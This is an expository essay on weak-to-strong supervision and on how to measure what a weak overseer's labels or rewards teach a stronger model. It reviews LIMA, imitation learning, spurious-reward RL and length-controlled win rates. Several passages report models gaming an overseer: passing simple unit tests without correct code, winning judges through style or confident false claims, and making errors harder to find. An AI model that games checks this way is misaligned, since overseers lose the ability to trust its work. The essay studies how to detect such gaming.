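Both students can represent everything, and both end up as inaccurate as their overseer. But the student that learns the error slowly is far more accurate than its overseer for a long time, and stopping training near step 30 would preserve nearly all of that advantage. The other student's error never falls below 0.20 at any point in training. In the artificial experiments by Yao and colleagues, students that began close enough to the truth also soon beat the overseer, then slowly drifted back towards its errors over 2,000 steps.

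The 2023 trend is evidence that large language models learn small models' errors slowly. It is much weaker evidence about people's errors, which may be easier for a model trained on human writing to copy. A more capable model would probably represent both the truth and those errors more clearly, which could weaken or reverse the trend.

People's errors probably also differ in how quickly a student learns them. Momentary slips follow no simple rule, so the student has to learn them one by one. A preference for longer answers applies to every comparison and takes only one feature to represent. Stopping training early may therefore protect the student from an overseer's slips much better than from her stylistic preferences.

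## How far fine-tuning changes more than style

An overseer's corrections can make a student more accurate only if fine-tuning can change accuracy. According to the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, fine-tuning mostly changes format. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a language model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A pretrained model can continue a question as an expert or an internet troll would, and on this view fine-tuning mainly gets it to answer like a helpful assistant.

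If that is right, a small number of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a large LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, taking 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum and writing most of the others themselves. The requests were varied, but the answers all had the style of an AI assistant.

Crowdworkers then compared the model's answers to 300 requests with other systems' answers. They rated its answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples. When the researchers added 30 sample conversations to the training data, the share of excellent replies in conversation rose from 45% to 76%.

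These comparisons count ties in the new model's favour, so people still preferred GPT-4 in 57% of cases. More importantly, they measure which answer people liked, and people often miss errors in fluent text. In one conversation printed in the paper, the model correctly names Neil Armstrong as the first person to step onto the Moon, but later gives a vivid account of the Apollo 11 landing in which Buzz Aldrin steps out before him. The model had the right fact from pretraining, but fine-tuning on 1,000 examples had not made it use that fact reliably.

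### Imitating a stronger model

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, examined how misleading such ratings can be. They fine-tuned small open models on answers from ChatGPT, a more capable model, which is the reverse of weak-to-strong supervision. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

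The imitators had certainly learned the style. Before training, LLaMA wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. After training on the most data, it did so in 81%, about as often as a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Accuracy on factual questions about topics covered by Wikipedia was another matter:

| Training data | Smaller LLaMA | Larger LLaMA |
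|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Wide range of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on conversations lowered both models' scores, although some of the drop may come from the form of the answers, because the test required an exact match and a chatty answer can be right and still fail. Training on short factual answers helped, perhaps partly because short answers are more likely to match exactly.

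Gudibande and colleagues agree that fine-tuning mostly helps a model extract knowledge it already has. They also warn that training a model on facts outside that knowledge may teach it to guess. So even a correct answer can be a harmful correction if the student has no way to verify it.

### Reasoning errors keep falling

A year later, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on tasks with right answers. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that take several steps to answer. Scores kept rising with more data, roughly following a power law, in proportion to the number of examples raised to the power 1/b. If b were 4, it would take 16 times as many examples to double the score.

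The researchers then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. The Llama 3 models had made most of their progress on format after about 100 examples, but their reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training sets grew to 1,000 examples and beyond. Anyone who stopped training at 100 examples and skimmed the answers would have seen neatly formatted solutions and might have concluded that the model had learned the task.

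They also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and others on 1,000 examples of a particular task. GPT-4o compared the answers using the same instructions as in the LIMA study:

| Training data | Maths: correct | Maths: preferred by GPT-4o | Multi-step questions: correct | Multi-step questions: preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA examples | 14.7% | 84.4% | 21% | 20% |
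| Examples of the task | 46.5% | 0.24% | 36% | 57% |

In maths, GPT-4o almost always preferred the model that got less than a third as many answers right. Its preference matched accuracy on the multi-step questions, but someone relying on it would not know when the two matched.

Another experiment used 100 news events from after the model's pretraining data ended. Some questions required combining an event with an older fact, such as naming the father of the artist with Spotify's most streamed song of 2023. When the researchers put the event in the prompt, the pretrained model's score on these questions rose from 12% to 34%. A copy first fine-tuned on multi-step reasoning, with none of this news, went from 27% to 71%. When the researchers fine-tuned the two models on the events instead, the gains were much closer, at 25 and 28 points. The reasoning examples had apparently changed more than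 the model's style, by teaching it to make better use of facts in the prompt.

Raghavendra and colleagues call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Their results count against the claim that a few examples are enough for any task. The results are weaker evidence that fine-tuning created new abilities because, as the researchers acknowledge, the models may have learned to apply reasoning they already had.

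### Changing only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to isolate the superficial part of fine-tuning and measure it. A language model chooses its next token, a word or part of a word, in two stages. Many layers first turn the text so far, x, into a list of numbers, f(x), which reflects how the words relate to each other. The output layer, a table of weights W, then turns that list into a score for every possible token:

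scores = W f(x)

The researchers took a pretrained LLaMA 2 model and Meta's chat version of it. They kept all the earlier layers of the pretrained model fixed and adjusted only W, so that the model's next-token probabilities came as close as possible to the chat model's. The adjusted model could choose different words, but it processed the text as before. They imitated the chat model instead of fine-tuning on new examples to copy what the chat model had learned without adding anything.

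| Model | Harmful answers to harmful requests | Maths correct | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, pretrained | 66% | 3.7% | 34% |
| 7B, new output layer | 0% | 14.0% | 66% |
| 7B, chat version | 0% | 23.0% | 68% |
| 13B, pretrained | 80% | 6.6% | 23% |
| 13B, new output layer | 0% | 22.6% | 55% |
| 13B, chat version | 0% | 32.4% | 71% |

The new output layer alone removed harmful answers and, in a separate test, toxic ones. Across the two models, it achieved 58% of the chat version's gain in maths and 78% of its gain in truthfulness. The smaller model nearly matched the chat version in truthfulness, but the larger one did not.

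In one problem, a bakery customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The pretrained model added the three prices and got $203. With the new output layer, it got the correct subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694.

Chen and colleagues describe the step-by-step layout as a stylistic pattern, yet it replaced a wrong method with a right one. A language model bases each token on everything it has written so far, so once it has written down the cost of the donuts, it can use that result in later steps. Rearranging a finished solution into numbered steps changes only its surface form, but if the model adopts that layout before solving the problem, the solution may change too. An overseer who always prefers numbered steps could therefore make a student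 more accurate without noticing any errors, at least on problems where writing out the steps helps.

The researchers also transferred the smaller model's adjustment to the larger one. They learned how chat training had changed the scores of the pretrained model's most likely tokens, rather than using f(x), which differs between models. Applying this pattern to the 13B model raised its maths score from 6.6% to 16.8%, about 40% of the gain from its own chat training. The 13B model evidently had some unused mathematical ability that a pattern from a smaller model could bring out.

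### Measuring fine-tuning in bits

Much of this dispute depends on what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define it by how much information someone has to add to a model. They call the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task its *task complexity*:

C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ }

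Here T is the task, δ the target score and P a program. If the program can also use a model's weights, θ, the complexity becomes

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

A program that solves school maths problems from scratch would presumably be enormous, because it would have to understand English as well as do the sums, but one that can call on a pretrained model might need only a few instructions. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many tasks have high complexity without the model and low complexity with it. The difference is the information the model contains about the task.

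Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so the researchers looked for short ones that worked. Each program contained a prompt, some training examples or a small set of extra weights. The researchers measured prompts and examples by their length after compression with the model itself. Text to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a word with a probability of 50% takes one bit and a word with a probability of 1% takes almost seven. The model's original weights and standard software libraries didn't count towards the length.

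Without help, the three pretrained models in the paper solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K maths problems. The largest, Olmo3 32B, reached 72.2% with a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes. Going by the script sizes listed in the paper, at least 2,800 of those bits were ordinary Python code, which leaves less than 200 bytes for the prompt or examples. With a 151-kilobyte program, the model reached 78.4%, and longer programs did only slightly better.

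The amount of information needed depends on the target score, which helps to explain the disagreement with Raghavendra and colleagues. A tiny program can provide most of an improvement, while the remaining errors take far more data to remove. Chen and colleagues were measuring something different. They restricted where the change could happen, but an output layer contains many millions of weights. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the output layer of Olmo3 7B on GSM8K, the resulting program was neither short nor accurate.

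Post-training made it possible to draw out Olmo3 7B's ability to solve GSM8K problems with much shorter programs. The pretrained model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score of 67.6%. After the developers' full post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits had little effect. But the post-training data included GSM8K training examples, which the researchers acknowledge could partly explain the result. Information that once had to be in the program may have moved into the weights.

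The smaller SmolLM3 fits the hypothesis less well. Its pretrained version reached its best score, 58.4%, only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model. A shorter program may exist, since the method gives only upper limits on program length. The researchers also couldn't estimate a task's complexity without a model, so they had to assume that tasks like school maths are complex to begin with.

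### Selecting an ability or teaching one

A correction can contain very little information and still decide whether an answer is right. "Check each candidate in the original equation" is only 45 characters long, but it can change a student's answer from "2 or −1" to "2" by getting the student to use an ability it already has. So fine-tuning can make a model's work much more accurate even if it adds little knowledge.

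Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a student absorbs from its labels. Before training on each example, they record how many bits the student would need to encode the label, using the same −log₂ p. They then subtract the average number of bits the fully trained student needs for a new label:

information absorbed = sum over examples of (bits for this label − bits for a new label after training)

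Suppose a student can already tell right solutions from wrong ones but doesn't know whether the label 1 means "right" or "wrong". It gives each label a 50% chance, so the first label it sees gives it one bit of information. Later labels add none, because the first already shows what 1 means. That one bit raises the student's accuracy from 50% to 100%.

Suppose another student must learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Over 1,000 examples, the number of bits needed to encode each label falls steadily from one to zero, so the student absorbs about 500 bits. Its accuracy also rises from 50% to 100%. As Donoway and colleagues point out, you can't tell from accuracy before and after training whether the training elicited an ability or taught it. A student absorbs almost no information from random labels, however many there are, because learning them doesn't help it predict new ones.

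The difference matters a great deal if the overseer is weak. Suppose she labels 70% of solutions correctly and her errors are random. The first student only has to work out which label means "right", and the majority of 25 labels will show this correctly about 98% of the time. It can then judge every solution correctly, even though the overseer mislabels about 30% of them. The second student gets at most 0.12 bits of information about the truth from each label, so it would need at least 4,200 labels to learn 500 bits. If the overseer can do no better than guess on these problems, no number of labels will be enough.

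Elicitation on this scale could explain why students often outperform their overseers, and why Burns and colleagues found that five weak labels in a prompt could work as well as plain fine-tuning on many more. It also makes systematic errors more dangerous, because a few labels from an overseer who favours polished answers could be enough to elicit answers that look right instead of correct ones.

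### A small signal can point the wrong way

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) provides evidence that fine-tuning can move a model's answers towards or away from what it represents internally. Laubrock compared six pretrained models with their post-trained versions, using linear probes to measure what information their activations contained. One task was to judge whether statements, including some containing "not", were true. Probes could identify the true statements almost perfectly in every model, but several pretrained models answered poorly, a problem that post-training largely fixed.

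On another task, post-training had the opposite effect. The models had to say whether a person or an AI had written a German text, and post-training made their answers worse on average. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not. In several cases, the models rated human texts as more likely to be AI-written than the AI texts.

Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled newspaper texts to one set of fine-tuning data. The model's judgements improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became worse than chance on chat messages, apparently because the features that indicate AI writing in news indicate human writing in chat. A better overseer of newspaper texts could not have prevented this, because the labels were already correct and a rule that fits all of them may still be wrong for chat.

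### What remains unproved for a weaker overseer

None of the experiments with short programs tested whether a weaker overseer could find such a program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues counted the length of the finished program, not the work of producing it. They had a large set of correct solutions to draw on, tried many settings, and kept the programs that scored best against the answer key. A useful 200-byte prompt is easy to copy once found, but an overseer who can't check the answers may have trouble telling it from a prompt that only makes the answers look better.

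The weaker overseer may sometimes be unnecessary. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that a method using no outside labels matched or exceeded human supervision on a variety of tasks, including training a general-purpose assistant. This is good news for eliciting abilities beyond the overseer's own, and another reason why experiments with weak labels need control runs.

There is much less evidence that fine-tuning can teach a student abilities it lacks. Gudibande and colleagues found that training small students on even a stronger model's answers did little to improve a wide range of abilities, although the training data was tiny compared with pretraining data. Raghavendra and colleagues obtained lasting gains in reasoning, but they used correct examples and studied only supervised fine-tuning, leaving open what reinforcement learning might add. A student that fails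 to improve may still have the ability, because there may be a short program that would bring it out but that no one has found.

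## How to measure what corrections taught

Fine-tuning can raise a student model's score even if the labels contain no useful information. Suppose the student can answer many test questions correctly but writes its answers in paragraphs that the marking program can't read. Training it on any one-word labels, right or wrong, will teach it to answer in one word and raise its score. To find out what the overseer contributed, researchers need to compare training on the overseer's labels with training on labels that have the same format but no information about the questions.

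### Four runs

The comparison uses one student, one set of questions and the same training settings throughout. To make the shuffled labels, researchers take the overseer's labels and hand them out to the questions at random. The format and the number of each label stay the same, but a label no longer has anything to do with its question. This invented example has 1,000 two-option test questions, of which the overseer gets 60% right:

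| Run | Student's score | What the change from the previous run measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted but untrained | 40%, with many unreadable answers | |
| Trained on shuffled labels | 58% | Learning the format, and any other effect of training that doesn't need informative labels |
| Trained on the overseer's labels | 66% | The information in her labels |
| Trained on ground truth | 80% | The cost of her errors |

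PGR is (66 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.30, which looks like a modest success for the overseer. The student gained 26 points over the prompted run, but training on shuffled labels, which carried no information about the questions, also produced 18 of those points. Only the other eight depended on what the overseer knew. Training on correct labels scored 22 points above the shuffled run, so the overseer's labels provided 8/22, or about 36%, of the benefit of correct ones.

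The untrained student's 40% is lower than the 50% it would get by guessing, which suggests a problem with the test. Perhaps the marking program couldn't read 310 of the answers, and the student got 400 of the other 690, or 58%, right. The student also scored 58% after training on shuffled labels, so that training may have taught it only to answer readably. If so, a clearer prompt or a more forgiving marking program would have raised the score just as much.

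Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured progress from the untrained student's score, which would give (66 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 65% here. But this measure counts learning the format as a benefit of the labels. Their untrained student scored 0.0% on chess puzzles, so some of its later gain may have come from learning how to write down a move. For chess, random legal moves would be a better control than shuffled labels, because a move from one position is usually illegal in another.

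Shuffled labels can also make the student less accurate. On two-option questions they push it towards giving each option a 50% chance, and with enough training it may stop using what it knows. The eight-point difference would then exaggerate the overseer's contribution. Researchers can check whether accuracy rises and then falls during the shuffled run. They should also repeat every run, because two runs on the same labels can give different scores. With 1,000 questions, the choice of questions alone gives the eight-point difference a standard error of about two points. Even a reliable difference doesn't show whether the labels taught the student something new or elicited what it already knew.

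### Splitting the results by whether the overseer was right

The 66% can be broken down further:

| | Overseer right | Overseer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student right | 540 | 120 | 660 |
| Student wrong | 60 | 280 | 340 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The student agrees with the overseer on 540 + 280 = 820 questions, or 82%. They disagree on 180, and the student is right on 120 of those. If it had disagreed at random, it would have been right on only about 72, so it must have some knowledge of its own.

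The student might have given the 120 correct answers without the overseer's labels, so they don't prove that weak supervision taught it to go beyond her. Suppose the 580 correct answers in the shuffled run were spread evenly, with 348 on questions the overseer got right and 232 on questions she got wrong. Her labels then added 192 correct answers where she was right and removed 112 where she was wrong, reducing the 232 to 120.

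The two models probably find some of the same questions hard, so the shuffled run might have fewer than 232 correct answers in that column. If it had only 90, because the questions mislead both models, the rise to 120 would be some evidence that the overseer's labels helped the student on questions the overseer couldn't answer. Researchers therefore need the same breakdown for the shuffled run before they can interpret the 120.

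### Random rewards

A random reward is the reinforcement learning equivalent of shuffled labels. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards could produce most of the benefit of correct ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, with *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. They then replaced this reward with worse ones. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

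| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Judging by this model's improvement, an overseer who was wrong every time would have looked like an excellent teacher. The model had often given these wrong answers itself, and Shao and colleagues suggest that many were close to correct, so rewarding them still reinforced some good reasoning. That can't explain why the model also improved when rewards were assigned by coin flip.

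One explanation is that training made the model rely more on a habit it already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. It got 60.9% of the answers with code right, and 28.0% of those without. After training with random rewards, it eventually used code in 95.6% of its answers. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 points, nearly half the gain.

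A prompt could have a similar effect. When the researchers made the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points. The same opening cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Even irrelevant placeholder text helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports a 19.4% improvement from one such prompt over Qwen's default.

### How a coin flip can train a model

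The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each question and calculates an *advantage* for each:

advantage = (this answer's reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A coin flip is equally likely to give an answer a positive or a negative advantage, so the changes should cancel out.

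But GRPO also limits, or *clips*, how far each update can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token that starts at 50% has bounds of 40% and 60%. If its probability rises above 60%, positive advantages stop raising it but negative ones still lower it. Below 40%, the reverse happens. A token that starts at 85% has bounds of 68% and 102%. It can never reach the upper bound, so only the lower bound takes effect, and that pushes the probability back up. On this account, random rewards gradually strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write.

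When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, though some runs improved by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes the explanation. It derives limits on the size of the clipping effect and concludes that the effect can't directly improve performance. It argues that clipping instead makes the model's answers less varied, which may or may not help. For example, always giving its most common answer would improve a model's performance on a question it gets right 60% of the time, but worsen it on a question where it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

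### Does the effect hold for other models?

Shao and colleagues tested ten models, and the results depended heavily on the model family. Qwen2.5-7B, which doesn't specialise in mathematics, also improved, even when only wrong answers earned a reward. Smaller models were less likely to benefit from random rewards. Wrong, random and format rewards did little for most Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models and made some worse. In a revised abstract from February 2026, Shao and colleagues write that large gains on Qwen from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

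Part of the gain may come from underestimating the untrained model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than official or standardised evaluations did. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did under proper testing. They blame problems such as unsuitable prompts, answers that the marking program misread and limits on answer length.

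In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen's chat template, the standard wrapper around a user's request, substantially lowered the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score the model got without the template. They also found signs that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none word for word and answered only 2% correctly.

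Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, so that memorized answers would not help. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems that largely disappeared on the 10-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones quickly ruined the model's performance.

Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards work on MATH-500 because of memorised answers, not mathematical ability. The evidence for memorisation is strong, but their experiment does not fully support this conclusion because it tested long arithmetic. That is a narrower skill than solving competition problems, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memory, but it treats questions that go from wrong to right during training as leaked,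 which assumes part of what is in dispute.

Results on newer problems are still a reason for caution. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, written after the model's training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so these differences are small.

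Chen and colleagues report similar gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models and say contamination can't explain all of them. They also cite Oertell and colleagues (2025), who found that random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm. The effect is therefore well documented for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 but disputed elsewhere. Researchers can't assume that a control run on one student applies to another. A random-reward run also doesn't replace a shuffled-label run, because ordinary fine-tuning has no clipping.

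### Win rates for open-ended answers

Essays and advice usually have no answer key, so researchers often have a strong language model compare the student's answer with a reference model's answer and report how often the student wins (the raw win rate). Such judges tend to favour longer answers, so the raw win rate can rise because the student learned to write longer answers.

A *length-controlled win rate* estimates how often the student would win if the two answers were equally long. In a simplified version, researchers fit this formula to the judge's choices:

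log-odds of winning = q + b × (extra length)

Here b measures how strongly length affects the judge, and q is the log-odds that the student wins when the lengths are equal. Suppose a student wins 60% of comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and its answers are typically 100 words longer than the reference answers. If b is 0.3 per 100 words, then q is 0.11, which corresponds to a win rate of about 53%, so most of the student's lead came from length.

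A *style-controlled win rate* adds terms for features other than length, such as headings, lists and bold text. Neither length control nor style control works well if the student's answers are always much longer or more heavily formatted, because the data then has few pairs of similar answers from which to estimate the win rate at equal length and formatting.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), first circulated in October 2025, reports both raw and controlled rates. Its method starts with two versions of a small model, one from before preference training and one from after. When the small model writes an answer, it favours tokens that preference training made more likely. Each candidate token gets the score

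(1 − α) × log(p_after / p_before) + α × log(p_after)

where p_before and p_after are its probabilities in the two versions. Suppose preference training raised one token's probability from 20% to 40% and left another's at 50%. With α at 0.5, the scores are −0.11 and −0.35, so the small model writes the first token even though the second is more likely. A rule that excludes very unlikely tokens stops it from choosing nonsense.

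The larger student first learns to copy these answers, then trains on comparisons that rank them above its own. In the main experiments, Qwen2.5-3B supervised Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.2-3B supervised Llama3-8B. All four models could already follow instructions at the start. AlpacaEval 2 has about 805 varied requests and controls for length, while Arena-Hard has harder requests and controls for style.

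| Student and test | Raw win rate, before and after | Controlled win rate, before and after | Raw gain | Controlled gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AlpacaEval 2 | 30.2%, 51.9% | 32.3%, 43.0% | 21.7 | 10.7 |
| Qwen, Arena-Hard | 40.1%, 61.2% | 38.3%, 54.5% | 21.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | 28.1%, 41.2% | 28.1%, 38.3% | 13.1 | 10.2 |
| Llama, Arena-Hard | 25.2%, 43.3% | 24.7%, 43.6% | 18.1 | 18.9 |

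Controlling for length removed about half of Qwen's gain on AlpacaEval 2, but much less of Llama's. Controlling for style on Arena-Hard removed about a quarter of Qwen's gain and none of Llama's. So the students learned something judges liked besides length and formatting. Training the students directly on the small models' answers before preference training cut the length-controlled win rates to 17.8% and 13.7%.

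The gains also appeared with GPT-5 as the judge and in a partial check by people. This makes it unlikely that they depended on one judge's quirks, but different judges can favor the same style. The small models had also learned their preferences from an 8-billion-parameter reward model's rankings, so not all of the supervision came from a weaker source.

On seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, neither student's score moved by more than one point. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* reasonably presents this as evidence that training did no damage. But the large rise in win rates also came without a measurable improvement on questions with known answers. Open-ended answers might still have become more accurate in ways these tests don't cover.

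One printed example shows how hard it is to separate changes in substance from changes in form. Asked what Kevlar is made of, Qwen originally wrongly named hexamethylenediamine. After the first stage of training, it named the right chemical, phenylenediamine, in a longer answer with a numbered list. But it also said that manufacturers may use melt spinning, which doesn't work for Kevlar because the material breaks down before it melts. A judge could prefer the new answer for the corrected chemical, the list or both, and might not notice the new error.

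### What style controls miss

A controlled win rate can only account for features that somebody measured. An answer with the same length and layout as its rival can still win by sounding more confident, or by making a false claim that the judge misses, because the formula models the judge's choices and doesn't test whether the answers are true. The adjustment can also remove real improvements. If the student writes more because it now includes a necessary check, the formula may count some of the improvement as an effect of length.

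Researchers can test the effect of style directly by rewriting the original student's answers in the trained student's style without changing any claims. Judges then compare the trained student's answers with both the originals and the restyled versions. RM-Bench uses a similar method to test reward models. If the trained student's answers beat the originals 65% of the time but beat the restyled versions only 52% of the time, most of the preference was for style.

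The rewriting must leave the errors in place. A capable model might correct the mathematics while adding headings, since models often repair errors that nobody has pointed out, as in the experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues. Researchers should check that the claims are the same after rewriting, or change the formatting with a simple program instead of a model.

For code, *unit tests* run the program on chosen inputs and check the outputs. A well-commented program can still fail them. The tests need to cover unusual cases and differ from those used in training, because a student can learn to pass simple tests without writing correct programs, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. For mathematics, answer keys check the final answer but not the reasoning.

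Experts can check work that has neither tests nor an answer key, but they miss errors too. Planting known errors in the work shows roughly what share they miss, which can be used to estimate the total. Suppose experts find 30 errors in the original student's answers and 18 in the trained student's. If they caught 50% of the errors planted in the original answers but only 30% of those planted in the more polished ones, the estimated totals are 30 / 0.5 = 60 and 18 / 0.3 = 60. By this estimate, training made the errors harder to find without reducing their number. The method assumes that planted errors are about as easy to spot as real ones.

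### Harder questions than the overseer could judge

Weak supervision is most useful if it improves work that the overseer can't judge, so researchers should also test the student on questions that are too hard for the overseer. EleutherAI points out that even if a student generalises well from weak labels, somebody has to verify this with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision. In an experiment, that signal can come from experts or from a program that generates problems along with their answers. Wu and colleagues built an arithmetic generator that can produce problems of any length, so researchers can make the test as hard as they need.

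Two studies from 2024 give reasons for optimism. Hase, Bansal and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained or prompted models with easy questions and tested them on hard ones, ranging from primary-school science to university-level subjects. They measured

(score with easy labels − score without labels) / (score with hard labels − score without labels)

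and usually got between 70% and 100%. Easy examples were therefore almost as useful as hard ones, even for answering hard questions.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, by Sun, Yu and colleagues, describes reward models trained on easier mathematics problems and used to score solutions to harder ones. A 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on MATH-500 by writing 1,024 solutions per problem and using a reward model to choose between them. Human supervision covered only the easier problems. This suggests that the ability to recognise a good solution can carry over from problems with human labels to harder ones without them.

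But the easy labels in both studies were largely correct. A real overseer makes mistakes on easy questions as well, and Burns and colleagues found that even correct labels for easy chess puzzles didn't improve performance on hard ones. To separate the effect of her errors from the jump in difficulty, researchers can run the comparison on hard questions and add a run with correct labels for the easy ones. In this invented example, all the scores are on hard questions:

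| Training labels | Score on hard questions |
|---|---|
| Shuffled | 51% |
| Overseer's labels on easy questions | 52% |
| Correct labels on easy questions | 63% |
| Correct labels on hard questions | 70% |

Correct easy labels close 12 points of the 19-point gap between shuffled labels and correct hard ones, so much of what they elicit carries over to hard questions. The overseer's labels close only one point. Her mistakes are a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of the questions, so she would do better to check her easy labels than to attempt harder ones. If correct easy labels had scored 52%, the same as hers, checking them would have helped little.

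### What each measure can establish

| Measure | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| PGR | How far the student got from the overseer's score towards the strong ceiling | Whether her labels caused the gain |
| Gain over the prompted run | The total effect of training | How much was learning the format |
| Gain over shuffled labels or random rewards | Whether informative labels or rewards made a difference | Whether they taught an ability or elicited one |
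| Results split by overseer correctness | Where the student agrees with her errors and, with the same split for the control run, how training changed this | Whether a correct answer came from her labels, if there is no control run |
| Raw win rate | Which answers a judge prefers | Why the judge prefers them |
| Length- or style-controlled win rate | Whether a preference remains after adjusting for measured features | Whether the preferred answers are correct |
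| Restyled answers | How much of a preference comes from style | Whether the claims are true |
| Unit tests and answer keys | Whether the outputs are right on the cases tested | Whether untested cases or the reasoning are right |
| Expert checks with planted errors | Roughly how many errors remain | How many errors remain of kinds that experts can't recognise |
| Harder questions with known answers | Whether gains extend beyond what the overseer can judge | Whether they extend to questions nobody can check |
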